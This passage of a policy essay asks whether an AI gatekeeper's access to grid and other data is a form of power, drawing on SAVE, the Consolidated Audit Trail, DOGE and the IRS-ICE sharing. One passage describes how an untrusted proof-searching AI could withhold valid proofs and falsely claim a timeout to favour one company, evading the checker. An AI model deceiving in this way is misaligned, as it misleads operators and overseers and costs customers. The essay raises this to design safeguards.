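|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative bound | Live readings | Everyone outside the operator | None | Approve plans that are safe only in normal conditions |
| Contract | The operator's internal state | Everyone outside the operator | Long to negotiate, almost none in use | Cover one event that breaks several promises |
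| Secure computation | Each participant's figure | The gatekeeper and the other participants | Very short for a total; about 2 minutes for flows on a small grid, at least 70 with preparation | Finish a simple sum if a participant drops out |
| Differential privacy | A change of limited size in one participant's data | Anyone who sees the result | Almost none for single readings, a day for daily batches | Give precise live values |
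| Protected hardware | Exact readings during the calculation | The gatekeeper's owner and staff | Short | Protect data if the chip has a flaw |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The data behind a statement | Whoever checks the proof | Possibly longer than one step for a complex simulation | Show that a gauge was right |
| Exchange with labels | Fields that a user may not see | Users without permission | One request to each operator | Control what a permitted user works out |
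| Fewer or coarser verdicts | The exact spare capacity | Companies that submit plans | None, but users waste capacity | Hide that conditions have changed |

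## Whether access to the data is a form of power

A gatekeeper that can refuse an action has an obvious kind of power. Its data reach, the range of organisations and activities whose data it can see, may be another kind, which would remain even if the gatekeeper could only give advice. The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever holds the feeds knows more about each operator than the operators know about one another.
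2. This knowledge lets the holder change what operators do, or operators change it themselves because they know the holder can see them.
3. The holder needs no formal authority for either.

If power means being able to change what others do, access to data is a form of power, separate from the power to refuse. Its holder could be the AI, the organization that runs it, or a government that can make that organization hand over data.

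Two imaginary gatekeepers help test the premises. The *adviser* receives full live feeds from 20 operators but can only recommend plans. The *veto-holder* can refuse any plan but sees only contracts, such as the pipeline company's promise of 50 bar of pressure until 20:00. Real projects could resemble either one. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann expects some systems to give certified advice, for example planning tools that attach checkable guarantees to their recommendations, and others to control equipment automatically.

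### What the holder knows

At 16:01 on the day of the compressor fault, the pipeline company knows that it can't supply all the power stations, but it doesn't know which power companies have spare capacity. Each power company knows about its own stations but hasn't yet heard about the fault. The adviser has both kinds of data, so it can work out that 2,000 MW will be missing and which companies could replace it.

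The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that a central planner could not collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place and is scattered among millions of people. An engineer may know, for example, that a certain valve sticks in frost. The American winter storms showed how much of this knowledge official documents can leave out.

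Hayek's argument does not refute the first premise, because the premise compares the holder with other operators, not with the engineer. The holder can know less about a station than its staff do and still know far more about it than rival operators do. His argument is a better reason to expect that a holder who tries to steer the operators will sometimes steer them badly.

The veto-holder has little or no informational advantage over the operators. It learns a little that other operators don't if the contracts are private, such as that the pipeline company has lowered the pressure it promises to 40 bar, but nothing extra if the operators publish them. It can refuse plans in either case, so its power to refuse doesn't depend on how much data it can see.

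### An adviser with no authority over voters

The closest real system to the adviser is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which checks citizenship. The US government has run it since 1986, originally to check whether noncitizens qualified for public benefits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states check many people at once. States then ran tens of millions of voter records through it, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

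SAVE cannot remove anyone from a voter roll. It either confirms that a person is a citizen or returns a request for more information. If it still cannot confirm citizenship, the state or local agency must contact the person and ask for proof, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) explains. A Louisiana voter had become a citizen, but her Social Security record did not show it. The court accepted that she would probably have had to supply proof, and that this burden was enough to support a lawsuit.

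CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* reports that a district judge found in June 2026 that some states had used the system to remove citizens from their voter rolls by mistake. The judge blocked the expanded system for breaking three laws, but in September the Supreme Court let it resume while the case continues.

SAVE is good evidence for the second premise because its results changed what voters had to do. It also shows that the third premise is too strong. The results matter because states control the voter rolls and have to follow up when SAVE cannot confirm someone's citizenship. The holder of the data doesn't need authority of its own, but someone with authority usually has to act on what it reports.

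A grid company would probably act on most of the adviser's reports. If its managers ignored a warning and a blackout followed, they would have to explain their decision to the regulator. Following the advice would be safer for their careers even when they doubted it, so the adviser could have something close to a veto.

Collecting the data can also change what operators do, even before anyone uses it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers to make societies "legible" to officials, who could then tax and conscript people they had never met. People also had to fit their lives and land to the registers.

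A conservative bound would put similar pressure on operators. Suppose a 50 MW station burns gas from nearby farms under an informal arrangement that has never failed. The adviser has neither a data feed nor a contract for this gas, so it recommends planning as if the station did not exist. To earn money from reserve, the owner has to install a gauge and sign a standard contract. This may well make the grid safer, but the farmers lose an arrangement that suited them. The veto-holder would push the owner in the same direction more strongly, because it could refuse any plan that relied on the station.

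### Power that nobody uses

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, the holder could dominate people without ever misusing its data. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices, whether or not anyone uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

On this definition, the adviser could dominate operators more than the veto-holder does. A rule can require the veto-holder to allow every plan that comes with a valid certificate, which leaves it little room for arbitrary refusals. A rule about what an adviser must mention is much harder to write.

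The same idea underlies a dispute over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that tracks every order for US-traded shares and listed options, including any changes, from the moment a broker receives it until it is carried out or cancelled. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC required exchanges to plan the system in 2012, approved their plan in 2016 and heard in July 2024 that it was fully in place. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the volume in the 2016 plan.

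SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce objects to the CAT, though she expresses full confidence in the SEC's present staff in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*. She worries that an ill-intentioned regulator could follow all the required steps and still use the database "to stalk personal or political enemies". The SEC has asked the public how to stop its own staff, or an exchange's, from monitoring people out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

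The SEC has already made the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) harder to abuse. Since January 2026 the CAT no longer has to collect customers' names, addresses or years of birth. It still gives each customer a code that links their trades across brokers and markets, and a regulator who wants the name has to request it separately. An abuser therefore needs more time and leaves more traces, but can still reach the same result.

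American judges have disagreed about how much access to data matters when nobody has been shown to misuse it. Two rulings concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025. In August 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had kept DOGE out of education and personnel records. Truthout's *Federal Court Allows DOGE Access to Sensitive Data on Millions of Americans* quotes the majority as noting that the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had examined their particular records.

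In October 2026 a judge in another case ruled that the federal personnel agency had broken privacy law by giving 20 people from DOGE access to at least 14 systems, mostly with administrators' permissions, without a demonstrated need. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, the agency had found no evidence that the 20 copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems. The first court was deciding on a temporary order, while the second was deciding whether the agency had broken the law, and only the second treated unnecessary access as a wrong in itself.

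Pettit's definition is too broad here. Every bank, hospital and tax office could misuse the data it holds, so the definition alone cannot show which of them should hold less. More useful questions are how much damage the holder could do and how likely somebody would be to notice. A gatekeeper could do a lot of damage because it would cover many sectors, and some kinds of misuse would be hard to notice because they would look like ordinary advice.

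### Four routes from data to influence

| Route | Adviser with full feeds | Veto-holder with contracts only | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreknowledge | Learns of faults before the market does | Learns of changed promises and its own refusals | The body running it, or dishonest staff |
| Selective disclosure | Chooses which facts and safe plans to report | Has few facts to choose from, but could hold back approvals | The AI, or the body running it |
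| Dependence | Operators give up their own checks and reserves | Operators cannot act without it | The body running it |
| Self-restraint | Operators avoid whatever might look bad | Operators are careful only about what their contracts cover | A government that can obtain the data |

Advance knowledge of a single firm's orders can be very valuable. In December 2022 the SEC charged two men over a $47 million scheme. It alleged that one of them, Williams, repeatedly traded just before or during large orders by the other man's employer, then closed his positions once the price had moved. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for financial regulation, says SEC staff used the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to uncover the trading. The same kind of data can therefore help insiders profit and help regulators detect them.

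The CAT would be of limited use to a trader who needs current data, because brokers and exchanges can send their records the following morning. A gatekeeper's feeds are live, and whoever holds them also knows what the gatekeeper is about to recommend. If each of 20 operators had one fault a year worth £150,000 to an early trader, dishonest staff could make £3m a year. That would be serious theft, and insider-trading law forbids it, but it is weak evidence of power, because the thieves would profit from what operators do without changing it.

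*Selective disclosure* changes what operators do. Suppose two plans would safely fill the 500 MW gap after the compressor fault. One buys from company A at £250 per megawatt-hour and the other from company B at £220. The adviser recommends A's plan, attaches a valid certificate and does not mention B's. Over three hours, the grid company pays £45,000 more than it had to. The grid company cannot tell that B's plan would also have passed, because only the adviser can see B's fuel supply.

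The certificate proves that the recommended plan is safe, but the adviser can still choose any safe plan. The grid company could regain some control by submitting its own plans and requiring the adviser to respond to each. It could also let an auditor rerun a sample of old decisions to check whether the adviser favoured one company.

The AI itself could exploit access to the data. The untrusted AI that searches for proofs needs the world model and current data to find a proof about the grid's present state. The least trusted part of the system therefore has much of the data access.

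The proof checker can reject a false proof but cannot detect when the AI has found a valid one and withheld it. To make B's plans fail, the AI could claim that it had run out of time. This would be believable because some proofs are too hard to find in five minutes. A second AI from another developer could search for the same proofs, although the two might fail in similar ways if they had similar training.

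*Dependence* grows as operators give up their alternatives. In 2021 the brokers' own regulatory body shut down an older record of share orders because the CAT had become reliable enough. The CAT is now the only source that lets regulators follow orders across all markets. In June 2026 the exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). The exchanges own the CAT, so they had a reason to defend it, but some also asked the SEC to take it over.

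The CAT's budget has also exceeded the SEC's original estimate of about $56 million a year. The exchanges first budgeted $248 million for 2025. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to $156 million, still almost three times the estimate.

A grid company could become dependent in a similar way. The pipeline feed saves it £9m a year in reserve costs. In the first year, it could refuse to pay more than that for the gatekeeper and go back to buying reserve. But if the owners of the unneeded stations then close them, keeping the same guarantee without the feed might mean disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand for three hours on 20 evenings a year. If every lost megawatt-hour costs customers £6,000, doing without the feed would cost them £540m a year. The body that runs the gatekeeper can use this to demand higher fees or more data.

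The veto-holder would create the same dependence with far less data. Dependence is therefore evidence that a service is hard to replace, and only partly evidence of how widely it can access data. A company could limit this dependence by keeping some old stations available.

*Self-restraint* by the people being watched needs no action by the data holder. In "The Dangers of Surveillance" (2013), the legal scholar Neil Richards argued that people who think someone is watching become more cautious about what they read, think and say. He added that watching gives the watcher power to blackmail, persuade or discriminate against them. Jonathon Penney's "Chilling Effects" (2016) provides some evidence of this caution. It found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance.

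These findings concern individuals, so they apply only loosely to pipeline companies. Much of a company's self-restraint would be welcome, for example if a power company stopped inventing faults to raise prices. But a manager might avoid a safe but unusual way of running a station because an official could ask about it later. Companies might also install fewer instruments to have less to report. The gatekeeper would then lose data it needs, and investigators of the next blackout would again find no record of the cause.

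### Operators have leverage too

An operator can threaten to withhold a feed that nobody else can supply. The pipeline company knows that its data save the grid company £9m a year, so it could ask for much of that sum, or for a promise that regulators will never see the readings. It gains leverage once the spare stations close. A weather forecaster has little leverage, because the grid company can buy forecasts from someone else.

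The threat to withdraw data works against both hypothetical gatekeepers. Without the feed, the adviser's recommendations become more cautious and more expensive. If the pipeline company withdraws its contract, the veto-holder has to refuse plans, and the public may blame it for the shortage. A power company with reserve capacity to sell would gain in both cases.

The CAT's history shows that firms supplying data can win concessions. Securities firms complained for years about its cost and its collection of personal data, and the SEC has since reduced both. An industry association also sued over the funding, and in July 2025 an appeals court struck down the SEC's funding order but left the database in place, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports. A second lawsuit challenges the whole system. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's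 *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the CAT and that it violates the Constitution.

A law could remove operators' leverage by requiring them to supply the feed, but the holder would then no longer need their consent to get the data. Who controls the holder matters much more if only the holder can end the arrangement.

### When a government wants the data

A government that can compel the holder of data to hand it over does not need its own feeds. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove "information silos". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) says that agencies must share unclassified records with one another and obtain unfettered access to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data in third-party databases. A gatekeeper for one of these state programmes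 could plausibly hold such data, although the order does not mention gatekeepers.

Congress gave tax records unusually strong protection after Watergate exposed abuses of taxpayers' information. It barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing the records with other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the IRS nevertheless began processing a request from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. It handed over 47,289 records before a judge stopped it, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

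The law required ICE to supply each taxpayer's name and address, but the IRS did not check that ICE had done so. A judge counted about 42,695 violations. Law & Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information* gives examples of address fields containing "Unknown Address" or the name of a jail. The software accepted any entry with a five- or nine-digit number where a postcode could be. An appeals court upheld the block on the sharing in September 2026, but FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports that other judges on the same court had refused to stop the sharing in a separate case that February.

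The IRS rules depended on somebody examining each request, and automation removed that person. A gatekeeper would also answer requests automatically, perhaps thousands of times a day. Any legal condition on its data would have to be built into the software, with tests to show that the software rejects requests that don't meet the condition.

A restriction on data access can lose its legal force even if it has worked so far. In the SAVE case, the plaintiffs relied on laws that protect Social Security and other personal records. The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that a 1996 immigration law "likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure elsewhere in the Code". This was an emergency order, and the final ruling may differ. But the records had remained outside SAVE for decades, and the government needed no new law to connect them. An operator that gives a gatekeeper data under today's rules risks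 a similar loss of protection.

Leaving the data with their owners gives limited protection against a government. A July 2026 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, found that agencies which keep separate databases but open them to one another can do much of what a central database allows, according to MeriTalk's *CDT Details Privacy, Security Risks of Government Data Consolidation*. A distributed exchange therefore protects better against a thief than against an authority that can order every operator to answer its queries. Secure computation and protected hardware could do more, because the body that runs the gatekeeper would have no readable data to hand over, although a government could still order that body to change the software.

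Work on a surveillance programme may continue even after public opposition ends the programme itself. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up Total Information Awareness to look for signs of terrorist plots in travel, payment, communications and other records. Congress restricted the project in early 2003, and DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. That September Congress cut off its funding but let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the *National Journal* reported that parts of the research had moved to an office linked to the National Security Agency. The project never became a working database of everyone's records, so it is not evidence of how officials would have used one.

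The CAT may soon come under closer government control as well. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it from the 29 exchanges and other bodies that own it. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would allow only authorised regulatory staff to use the data, and only for regulatory purposes. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, had asked for this change in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, mainly because of cost and poor governance. The change would make it clearer who is to blame for a failure, and Congress could cut the budget. It would also put a record of every investor's trades under the direct control of one government agency.

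### The case that legal limits work

One argument is that if ordinary legal limits are enough for grid operators and central banks, they should be enough for a gatekeeper. These bodies already hold sensitive data about many competing companies. Central banks see the accounts of the banks they supervise. The grid operator PJM receives the private offers of rival power stations every day, and few people regard it as a threat to liberty.

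This is partly because these bodies have little to gain from misuse. American regional grid operators such as PJM must be financially independent of the companies that trade in their markets. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem recommended in 2021 that the system operator be separated from National Grid, which also owned transmission lines, because of a possible conflict of interest. The operator became a publicly owned company, NESO, in October 2024. Pettit might approve of this remedy, because it removed a motive for misuse without waiting for proof that any had happened.

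No published study appears to measure how often grid operators' staff misuse confidential data, so their good reputation is weak evidence. There is more evidence on central banks, and it is mixed. Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in April 2017 after admitting that he might have confirmed confidential information to an analyst in a 2012 phone call. In 2015 a former New York Fed employee admitted passing confidential documents about a bank to a banker at Goldman Sachs, which paid $50 million to a state regulator. Both were caught and punished under the limits on confidential data, but in Lacker's case this took more than four years, and nobody knows how many others escaped.

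Legal limits were much less effective in the federal cases of 2025, where senior officials had chosen to share the data. The personnel agency already had a rule that users should get only the access their work requires, but its leaders ignored it. The judge in that case observed that even rigorous procedures cannot bind people who are willing to ignore them. The courts eventually intervened, but DOGE got access in early 2025 and the ruling came in October 2026.

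These cases suggest that ordinary limits control individual employees reasonably well but are much weaker against the people in charge. A gatekeeper would also be harder to supervise than PJM, because a regulator who understands electricity may not notice misuse of telecoms data.

Defenders of wide data reach also make a good argument that operators are already powerful because nobody else can see what they are doing. A power company that invents a fault to raise prices relies on its rivals and customers not knowing that the fault isn't real. Refusing to build a gatekeeper that could check the company's reports would let it keep that power.

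The original proposal for guaranteed safe AI addresses only one of the two kinds of power. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable, which would limit what a gatekeeper may allow. They do not ask for a similar decision about whose data the gatekeeper may see. Ammann comes closer in a 2026 thesis, asking how institutions can adopt such tools without losing the channels through which people hold those institutions accountable, but leaves the question open.
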